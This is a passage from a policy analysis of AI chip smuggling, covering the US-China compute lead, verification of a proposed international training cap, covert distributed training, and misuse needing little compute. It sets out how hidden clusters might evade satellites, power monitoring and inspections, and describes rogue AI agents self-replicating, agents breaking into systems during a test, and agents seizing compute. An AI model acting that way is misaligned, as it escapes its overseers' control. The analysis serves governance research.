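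Parrack thinks the United States can slow down because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, rather than a few months in research. With 3.5 times the compute, an American developer could cut its research compute by about 71% and still match its Chinese counterpart. If smuggling supplied a third of that counterpart's chips, removing them would let the American developer cut 81% instead. Either cut would be a drastic slowdown by the standards of 2026, so the United States could slow down drastically with or without the smuggling.

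The leader could also match its rival's research compute and still have far more left for deployment. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, a 9-to-1 advantage in total compute would leave the United States with 17 times as much as China for everything else. At 5-to-1, near the pessimistic end of the estimates, it would still have nine times as much.

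A pause uses up the lead faster than a slowdown does. If a leader with a six-month lead stopped all research and the follower continued at its present speed, the lead would last six months. If the follower had no smuggled chips, the lead would last about seven and a half months, based on Parrack's relation between compute and speed. The extra time could help the leader fix a particular flaw, but a country that can't risk a six-month pause probably can't risk a slightly longer one either. The follower might also slow down during the pause, because it would have no new American models to copy.

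Theft is a more serious threat to Parrack's argument than smuggling. If a rival steals a model's trained parameters or the methods behind it, the research lead can disappear almost immediately. Parrack cites earlier RAND work to argue that frontier developers are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state, and wants to use some of the time that pacing provides to improve security. Smuggled chips would make a stolen model more useful, since the thief needs compute to run it, but China's legal and domestic chips could already run it on a large scale.

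An article in Lawfare also rejects the claim that the United States can't regulate AI at home because China won't. It calls this one of two misguided assumptions behind US policy, the other being that denying technology to rivals will keep the United States ahead. Someone can therefore favour restraint without putting much faith in chip controls, whereas Parrack thinks the United States can accept restraint because of the lead in chips.

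On the median estimates, smuggling fails the relative test. It shortens the American lead in compute by a few months and the lead in capability probably by several weeks, but still leaves the United States with a large advantage. Smuggled and rented chips together come much closer to passing, as does smuggling at the top of Epoch AI's range, especially if Chinese chips turn out to be poor at training and AI research becomes mostly automated.

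### Whether legal sales matter more

Export licences can change the compute ratio more quickly than smuggling can. McGuire estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips, added to the 4.1 million H100e in the rough update, would have cut an 8-to-1 advantage to between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1. That would have shortened the compute lead by about six months, more than the 4.4 months attributed to smuggling.

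The loss would be greater still if sales to China left American customers with fewer chips. The Institute for Progress found that the factories and memory used to make H200s for China in 2026 would almost certainly have been used for chips for US-based customers instead. If every H200 sold to China reduced American users' compute by the same amount, the loss would be about seven months. Smuggled chips have a similar effect because they also come from a limited supply.

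The Institute for Progress estimated that clusters of the newer Blackwell chips have only a 1.5-fold advantage over H200 clusters in training. Chinese developers with enough H200s could therefore match American clusters for about 50% more money, and Beijing might subsidise part of the extra cost.

In practice, legal sales were a smaller source of chips than smuggling in 2026. Nvidia sold 70,000 to 95,000 chips in the autumn quarter, well below the 480,000 H100e that smugglers would have moved at their 2025 rate. Beijing's import restrictions kept out many of the chips that American controls no longer blocked. The Chinese government could lift those restrictions at any time, and releasing the 600,000 chips reportedly held in Hong Kong would shorten the United States' compute lead by about a month and a half.

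Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends looser controls, arguing that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict limits may not work and would needlessly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The case for protecting every month of the lead does depend on a critical period in which a few months could decide whether developers have time to make a system safe. If AI improves gradually for decades, a sale or smuggled shipment that saves China a few months matters much less, and so does the time a leader would lose by slowing down.

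## Whether leakage would break an international limit on training

A country that slows down alone needs to know roughly how much compute its rival has. If rivals agree to cap training, each also needs to know that the other isn't secretly running a forbidden project, which could take only a few thousand chips. Smuggled chips suit such a project because official records usually list them as held by a front company in another country.

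*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify a cap on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the lowest cap, so leaked chips threaten it more than the others.

### What the draft agreement would require

The draft would ban training new models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Further training of existing models would have a stricter cap of 10^23. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, many of them open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. They chose 10^24 because it is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 and below the level they expect to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms.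 They call these numbers best guesses.

Owners would have to declare any group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the rule by accident. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone who stayed under the size limit could only just break the main cap.

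The size limit protects less against further training of existing models. By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. The memory limit makes this harder for the largest models, since Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would not fit in the permitted 1,280 gigabytes even at four bits each.

The search for existing chips would start with the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues want inspectors at every site with more than 10,000 H100e on the first day, at those above 1,000 by day 10, and at those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest, even though the deadline for declaring them is 120 days. Domestic authorities would use sales records, interviews and sting operations, and could offer to buy chips. Foreign governments would check the results with satellites, inspections and their own intelligence. Scher and colleagues expect black-market chips to need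 a dedicated search, and think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

### How few hidden chips would be enough

Running at 40% utilisation, 325 H100s could reach the 10^24 cap in 90 days. That many chips would be 0.05% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, and slightly more than the orders of 200 or 300 chips that one Chinese trader described as typical. The table shows what larger hidden clusters could do, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

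| Hidden H100s | Share of median smuggled stock | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 | 0.05% | 0.5 MW | 90 days | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 14 MW | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 15% | 140 MW | 7 hours | 1 month |

Leaked computing power easily passes the concealment test for a training cap of 10^24 FLOP. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips would be enough for nearly 900 clusters of 325 H100s each.

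Breaking the cap would not in itself cause a catastrophe, however. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2026 would probably be weaker than models anyone can already download. The 10,000-chip cluster is more worrying, because in a year it could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, roughly what developers used for the frontier models of 2026. But if states had stopped development at that frontier, the hidden project would have spent a year reproducing models that already existed. To build anything more dangerous, it would need more chips, more time or better methods, as well as compute for experiments.

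A given number of hidden chips also matters more when an agreement limits everyone else more strictly. Plan A, a US-China deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, would let AI development continue in the open under verification. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Under MIRI's draft, the open projects would have stopped, so a hidden cluster that made any progress could eventually take the lead.

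### What could reveal a cluster of 10,000 chips

**Sales records** can show that chips are missing without showing where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to their owners but had confirmed the locations of only about 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, but it is 100 times the 10,000 chips needed here. For smuggled chips, the records lead to a front company, and investigators then have to question the people behind it.

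Satellite detection relies mainly on spotting cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres but must shed roughly as much heat as a far larger building. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is suspicious. An automated classifier cited by Koopmanschap and Barten recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. At a site with 1,000 H100e, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket.

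A cluster of 10,000 H100s is therefore close to the limit of what satellites can find. Published figures for its power draw range from 10 to 16 megawatts, depending mostly on how much they allow for cooling. Newer chips need less power for the same computation. Based on figures in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), air-cooled Blackwell servers could match 10,000 H100s on about 10 megawatts. Epoch AI thinks that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

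An electricity company would notice a new customer drawing 14 megawatts day and night, but it could not tell from the load alone that the customer was training AI, because smelters, paper mills and ordinary data centres also draw that much. There are few enough of these sites that inspectors could visit them all, as Scher and colleagues suggest doing with aluminium smelters. Parshall estimates that only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to disguise a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw 32 megawatts.

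A government could also avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some naval reactors already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to generate the power secretly. It could build the site underground, and satellites would then have to spot it during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers sites on the seabed, but it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

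Inspections can settle a suspicion quickly, because a room full of servers is easy to recognize from inside, but getting in is difficult. Under MIRI's draft, challenge inspections need approval from an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China and generally decides by consensus. Read literally, that could let either country block an inspection of its own site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

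### Whistleblowers and spies

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The first is security features inside the chips, and the next two use external devices to record network traffic and power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually use all six, but that the technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined cheat.

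The three layers based on people matter most for chips that smugglers have already delivered. Inspectors can't attach a meter to a server they haven't found, and the owner of a hidden chip can refuse any software update that would report its location. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the project, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

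A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. If n people know about a hidden cluster and each independently has a probability p of reporting it in a given year, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p were 1%, an invented value, the chance of a report within a year would be 63% with 100 people and 18% with 20. In practice, the chances are not independent, because a government would choose staff for their loyalty and could threaten all of them at once. But it couldn't easily limit the number who know to 20, because builders, electricians, cooling technicians and the brokers who supplied the chips would all know something, even if none of them knew what the chips were for.

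### How likely detection is

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which is the most optimistic published figure. Most of the chips are in enormous data centres, and many of the others can be traced through customer records. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, so the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100e. If one project could collect them all, it would have enough for 30 hidden clusters of 10,000 H100e each.

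Smuggled chips alone make up about 3% of the world's compute, by Epoch AI's median estimate. To find all but 1.5% of the world's compute, inspectors would have to find more than half of the smuggled chips, even if they located every other chip. This seems achievable if the Chinese government helps, but very ambitious if it doesn't.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They think inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more, mainly by satellite, if nobody tried to hide them. They also think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e with full confidence, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They base the 10,000 figure on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues similarly consider clusters of 10,000 relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search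 to become quite difficult below 100.

How long detection takes matters as much as how likely it is. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, probably before anyone found it, but would need ten months to reach 10^26. If inspectors found it after six months, they would have failed to enforce the cap but would still stop the project well short of the 2026 frontier. A low cap is useful partly because it makes a project illegal long before it becomes dangerous.

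### Training across many small sites

A cheat could also divide the chips among many small sites, each below the size that owners must declare. Ordinary training keeps the chips together because they all update a single copy of the model. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy, and the sites occasionally combine their changes. This requires far less communication between sites but some extra computing.

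Scattered smuggled chips are more useful to a secret project than to an ordinary developer, because a project evading the limit would want its chips dispersed anyway. At the median estimate, the smuggled stock would fill about 41,000 sites with 16 H100-equivalents each. The project would still have to recruit the buyers who hold these chips, or buy the chips from them.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a developer could use distributed training to exceed 10^24 FLOP, the scale of MIRI's cap, with less than $2 million worth of unmonitored hardware. Exceeding the European Union's threshold of 10^25 would take $31 million, and exceeding California's threshold of 10^26 would take $3.8 billion. Rahman concludes that technical countermeasures alone are insufficient, but that chip registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections and intelligence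 could together make such projects detectable again.

MIRI added the memory limit to its draft because of this research. Each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a limit on each site's memory also limits the model's size, and a smaller model needs more training to reach the same quality. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites by five.

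Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator to work out how many inspections it would take to catch such a network in the United States. The method starts from electricity use. Sixteen H100s need about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, and they run day and night. Few buildings use power that steadily. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load that stayed close to its peak. A small cluster with its own meter would therefore stand out, so a careful cheat would put it behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power.

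About 235,000 American sites use enough power for this. If a network has n clusters hidden among them, and inspectors choose sites at random for two years, the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster is:

inspections a year = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) ÷ 2

The first row of the table applies this formula to the MIRI cap. The other rows are Parshall's results, including a worst case in which small clusters can be hidden at much larger sites.

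| Size of secret run | Sites of 16 H100s | Inspections a year | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1–2 | 91,000–112,000 | – |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more sites, and inspectors need to find only one. Random inspections at the rate of the US workplace safety agency, about 30,000 a year, would probably catch a network large enough for 10^26 FLOP, but they couldn't enforce a cap of 10^24. Parshall assumes that inspectors always find hidden chips when they visit a site that has them, and doesn't consider sites that generate their own power.

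Electricity companies have found networks of this kind before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers stole power at about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using roughly as much as a 16-H100 cluster. Parshall reports that the province's utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the readings on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. That is encouraging, but if the number of growers stealing power fell in proportion to the theft, hundreds of sites still went undetected for years.

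MIRI argues that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites to maintain a network, and that somebody would surely report it. That is plausible for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Under the memory limit, Parshall's model gives about 34,000 sites for a run that size, but only about 300 for 10^26 FLOP. Parshall expects each site to need roughly one repair visit a year, so one or two technicians could look after 130 sites. At $500,000 per site, hardware for 300 sites would cost about $150 million, far below Rahman's estimate of $3.8 billion for the same amount of training. With estimates this far apart, it is hard to rely on cost or the number of people involved to prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP.

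*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, within a decade inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs.

### Whether the government is cheating

Smuggled chips are hidden from American officials, but not necessarily from Chinese ones. If the Chinese government wanted an agreement to work, it could order the traders who openly sell the chips to name their customers, and offer the owners a fair price. It would also control the electricity data that Parshall's method needs. Many of the chips would probably be found within months, because private owners would have had little reason to hide them from the Chinese government before the agreement.

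Most of these methods would fail if the Chinese government itself were cheating. It could falsify meter readings, silence witnesses and put the cluster at a military site. The United States would have to rely on satellites, spies, defectors and whatever inspections the agreement guaranteed. Smuggled Nvidia chips would be particularly useful for cheating, because Beijing could declare every chip in the official import records and leave the smuggled ones undeclared.

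China could obtain 10,000 H100e without smuggling by leaving about half of 1% of its own chips off its declaration. By the end of 2026, it will have made chips equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s. Those chips are harder to train on, and foreign experts can estimate Huawei's output from its supply of memory, but not precisely enough to detect such a small omission.

China would have the same worry about the United States, which has about 14 million H100e. An error of 1% in the American declaration could hide 14 clusters of 10,000 H100e each. An agreement that one such cluster could break would be at risk even without smuggling. Smuggled chips make the problem worse, particularly for the United States, but any workable agreement would have to tolerate some hidden chips on both sides.

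### How long hidden chips would stay useful

A hidden cluster would gradually wear out, because chips fail and under MIRI's draft the owner could not easily replace them. Inspectors would track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. They would also treat broken chips as working ones until they had certified that the chips were destroyed, which would cut off the supply of spare parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can track new chips successfully, they have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

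If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody could repair them, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have about 5,900 left after five years. Even if it ran until the last chip failed, it would perform only about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in total, or half that if a fifth failed each year. Failures would slow the project, but it would still match the frontier runs of 2026 before they stopped it.

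Better algorithms would make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a slower rate than the sixfold that Ho and colleagues estimate. At the threefold rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips when the agreement begins would need only about 120 chips four years later. Satellites could not find a cluster that small, because it would fit into one or two shipping containers.

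That is why the draft also bans research into better ways of training AI. Parshall, following Rahman, assumes that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year under such a ban. The same project would then need about 2,000 chips after four years instead of 120. The research ban therefore affects how long an agreement could survive a hidden cluster more than chip wear does. Compliance with the ban is also harder to check than the location of chips, because ideas can spread without leaving a physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including a group aimed at covert projects.

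A hidden project might also lack people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world could contribute to frontier research, few enough that intelligence agencies could notice if a group of them disappeared from public life. This obstacle weakens as AI systems take over more of the research, because a small team could use some of its hidden chips to run existing models that do much of the work. Fewer people would then know enough to report the project.

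### Rented chips

Rented chips threaten an agreement much less than smuggled ones. If the Oracle data centres that hold Tencent's rented chips are large enough, inspectors would reach them on the first day. Oracle could also cut Tencent off if it broke the rules. MIRI's draft agreement would let countries outside it rent chips from members, because monitors would see what the chips were doing, but Scher and colleagues say that members could ban this.

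A customer could try to hide a large run by dividing it among several providers, so that each saw only a small part that looked harmless. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit, and warns that it would be hard to detect unless providers shared information. Under an agreement like MIRI's, providers would all have to share that information with the same inspectors. The remaining danger would come from data centres in countries that refused to join, and from providers who helped their customers cheat.

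The US rule of November 2026 could therefore backfire by increasing smuggling. In the middle forecast for 2027, smugglers bring in 36,000 H100e to replace lost rentals, enough for three more hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each.

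## Whether leakage matters for harms that need little compute

The floor test is whether people could do the same harm without leaked compute. When the danger comes from a model anyone can already download, the answer depends on how many chips it takes to run or adapt it.

### What it takes to run or adapt an existing model

Memory sets the minimum number of chips needed to run a model, because the chips have to hold all of its parameters even if it uses only a fraction of them for each word. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has about 743 billion parameters. It fits on one server with eight H200s, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.2*, a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program. It also fits on eight H20s, and China has a large legal stock of those chips.

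Kimi K3 is nearly four times as large. vLLM's *Kimi K3* recommends two servers with eight H200s each. The cloud company Hyperstack describes running it on 32 of the older H100s for $64 an hour. At 32 chips a copy, the 758 H100s that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence could run 23 copies of Kimi K3, and the median estimate of the smuggled stock could run about 20,000.

Adapting a model takes somewhat more. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, and GLM-5.2 has 39 billion active parameters. Training it further on 100 million tokens, a fairly large set of examples, would take:

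6 × 39 × 10^9 × 10^8 ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

Eight H100s could do that in about two hours at 40% utilisation. Memory is again the harder constraint. Retraining every parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 12 terabytes in total, which would fill about 84 H200s. Many developers instead train a small add-on and leave the original parameters unchanged, which can reduce the requirement to one or two servers.

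### Help with biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a real laboratory without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

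The models made no significant difference to the main result, which was whether people completed the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

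This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further on average, and at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, more of them completed the step than people without AI. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

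The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It used models from mid-2025, and anyone can now download a model that scores much higher on general benchmarks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. On the other hand, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one process.

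Beginners gained much more from AI when they worked entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it made no clear difference on long written answers about virology. The contrast suggests that a lack of practical skill did much to hold people back in the laboratory. AI may help with that too as it gets better at interpreting photographs and video, but four in ten of the AI users in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image.

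Compute is not much of an obstacle in either setting. The heaviest user in the laboratory trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. GLM-5.2 would need about 10^17 FLOP to process that many, assuming two operations per active parameter per token. One H100 running at 10% utilisation could do this in less than 20 minutes. The user would need eight chips only because the model doesn't fit on fewer, and could share them with many other people.

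Safeguards on open-weight models are not much of an obstacle either. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Chip smuggling therefore has almost no direct effect on this route. Restricting access to laboratories and materials could help, and so could preventing the most capable models from being released for download.

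### Cyberattacks

Open-weight models are also close to the frontier in hacking. Lee and Barry (2026) compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

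The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar result in its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (summer 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

One of the institute's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. In July, CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, reported a joint test in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a complete success doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

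By December the best open-weight model had improved again. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Attempts like these cost very little. AISI estimated that a full attempt at the 32-step attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. In a harder and more expensive test, described in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. It didn't succeed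 against Chrome, although in *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) think better prompting or a stronger model might.

At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 buys 500 hours on one H100, or about two and a half days on an eight-chip server. One server could run about 140 such attempts a year, and 758 H100s could run about 13,000 a year. The median smuggled stock could run more than 30,000 a day. These numbers are rough because $1,000 is what the researchers spent, not a measurement of chip time. A single attack clearly needs no leaked compute. Searching a large share of the world's software before anyone could fix it would take much more compute, so compute could limit the size of a campaign. But defenders can run the same searches, and they have better models and more chips.

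People disagree about how much harm this will do. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries) that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be restricted to well-meaning users. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) defends his earlier argument that releasing a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would have accelerated existing risks without causing a sudden jump in harm. For example, an attacker who has found a flaw in a browser still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

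Lambert wrote this after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 and admits being nervous about the argument. So far the public evidence fits a costly period of repairs better than a catastrophe. But that evidence covers only the couple of months since GLM-5.3 became available, and a state planning a serious attack would have good reason to keep secret any vulnerabilities it found.

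### AI agents outside anyone's control

An AI agent could also use compute without anyone directing it. In a scenario called rogue replication, which METR analysed in 2024, an agent copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control. It then earns or steals money, rents more computers, and makes more copies. Such an agent could escape from a developer's systems, or someone could set up an open-weight model to behave this way.

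Early tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI suggested that five frontier models could do many of the tasks needed to replicate on their own but posed no credible threat of doing so. They divided replication into obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a developer's systems, installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there.

Those results are now out of date. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during a test, so at least some agents can gain access to computers without permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that agents might seize compute because developers train them to pursue difficult goals aggressively. But breaking into a system is much easier than running a large model on it for months without the owner noticing.

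There seems to be no published estimate from 2026 of how much compute such agents could buy or steal, but rental prices give a rough idea. Renting an H100 at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, so agents with a hypothetical budget of $10 million a year could rent about 570 H100s year-round. That is enough for about 70 servers the size of the one that runs GLM-5.2. If each server ran 50 agents at a time, together they would run about 3,500. With $100 million a year, the agents could rent ten times as many chips, which is still less than 1% of the median estimate of the smuggled stock.

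They could rent most of these chips without using the black market. The US rule of November 2026 covers large volumes of computing for Chinese companies, so it wouldn't stop an agent that used a front company in Europe to rent eight chips at a time. To stop this, governments would need cloud companies to check even small customers.

Smuggled chips could matter more once governments were trying to shut the agents down. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and most of the world's chips belong to large companies that would presumably cooperate. Agents would need chips whose owners couldn't or wouldn't cut them off. The smuggled stock could hold more than 80,000 copies of GLM-5.2, although the Chinese government would have its own reasons to track those chips down. Agents wouldn't need leaked compute to get started, but it might make shutting them down slower and less complete.

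### Military and surveillance use by states

States have far more money than criminals, but some of their military uses also need little computing power. Suppose an intelligence agency wanted GLM-5.2 to examine a million satellite images a day, at 1,000 tokens per image. The calculations would take two or three H100s at 40% utilisation, so one server could do the job. A few hundred chips could run dozens of such services, or retrain a model like GLM-5.2 on secret data.

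Tan writes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions require physical access to chips, while a customer can train models or analyse intelligence through the cloud. An army also can't depend on a data centre in Malaysia that an American order could cut off in wartime, so smuggled chips are more useful to it than rented ones.

Even so, China's military could get a few hundred chips without smuggling, because the government could give it some of the country's legal imports or domestic chips. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in procurement records, and most of the institutions behind them have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, but that many chips would fill only seven servers.

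Surveillance of a whole population can take far more, because the amount of computing grows with the number of people and cameras. Consider a state that has GLM-5.2 read every message that a billion people send, at 2,500 tokens per person per day:

10^9 people × 2,500 tokens × 2 × 39 × 10^9 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP per day

At 40% utilisation this would take about 5,600 H100s. Video needs much more. If the state had 100 million cameras and the model examined one image per minute from each, at 250 tokens per image, the work would take about 81,000 H100s. At one image per second it would take 4.9 million, more than all the AI compute China had at the end of 2026. The numbers of people, cameras and tokens are invented, but they show how quickly the requirement grows.

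| Use | H100e | Eight-chip servers | Compared with 758 H100s | Compared with median smuggled stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of GLM-5.2 | 8 | 1 | 1% | 0.001% |
| One copy of Kimi K3 | 16–32 | 2–4 | 2–4% | 0.002–0.005% |
| Retraining all of GLM-5.2's parameters | 84 | 11 | 11% | 0.01% |
| Uncontrolled agents spending $10 million a year | 570 | 71 | 75% | 0.09% |
| Reading a billion people's messages | 5,600 | 700 | 7 times | 0.8% |
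| 100 million cameras, one image a minute | 81,000 | 10,000 | 107 times | 12% |
| 100 million cameras, one image a second | 4.9 million | 610,000 | 6,400 times | 7 times |

Video surveillance is the only use in the table that could consume a large part of the leaked computing power. But a police state doesn't need a general-purpose model to watch every camera. Small, specialised programs can recognise faces and number plates with far less computing, and the state can save the large model for the images they flag. Surveillance also involves running finished models, and H20s and Chinese-made chips are better suited to that than to training. More chips would let the Chinese state analyse more of what it records, so leakage may help at the margin, but most of the capability would exist without it.

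### From leaked chips to published weights

Someone who needs only one server to misuse a good model still depends on someone else having trained and published it. Training Kimi K3 reportedly took a cluster of about 20,000 chips, many more than the 32 H100s that can run it. If a developer uses leaked compute to train such a model and releases the weights, the leak can contribute to misuse by people who have never used a smuggled chip.

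Kimi K3 may be an example, given the American allegation that Moonshot had access to restricted GB300s. It was less dangerous than its general scores indicated, at least for hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says this may be because Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that the weakness didn't last long.

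One can judge how much the leak contributed by estimating when the public would have had a similar model without it. If every Chinese open-weight model disappeared, people could still download Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka places about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Removing only the leaked chips should have a smaller effect, because Chinese developers would still have their other chips. The earlier estimate was that smuggling brings Chinese models forward by two and a half to seven weeks. The same method gives one to three months for smuggling and renting together. Both estimates assume that a developer with fewer chips would publish the same models later, but it might instead publish smaller ones or none at all.

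The delay could be longer if American companies release open-weight models partly to compete with Chinese ones. It could also be shorter, because an American company with enough legal chips could close the gap if it chose to. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in 2024, closer than Ergo was in 2026. Whether a dangerous model becomes public therefore depends on what companies decide to release as well as on who has chips.

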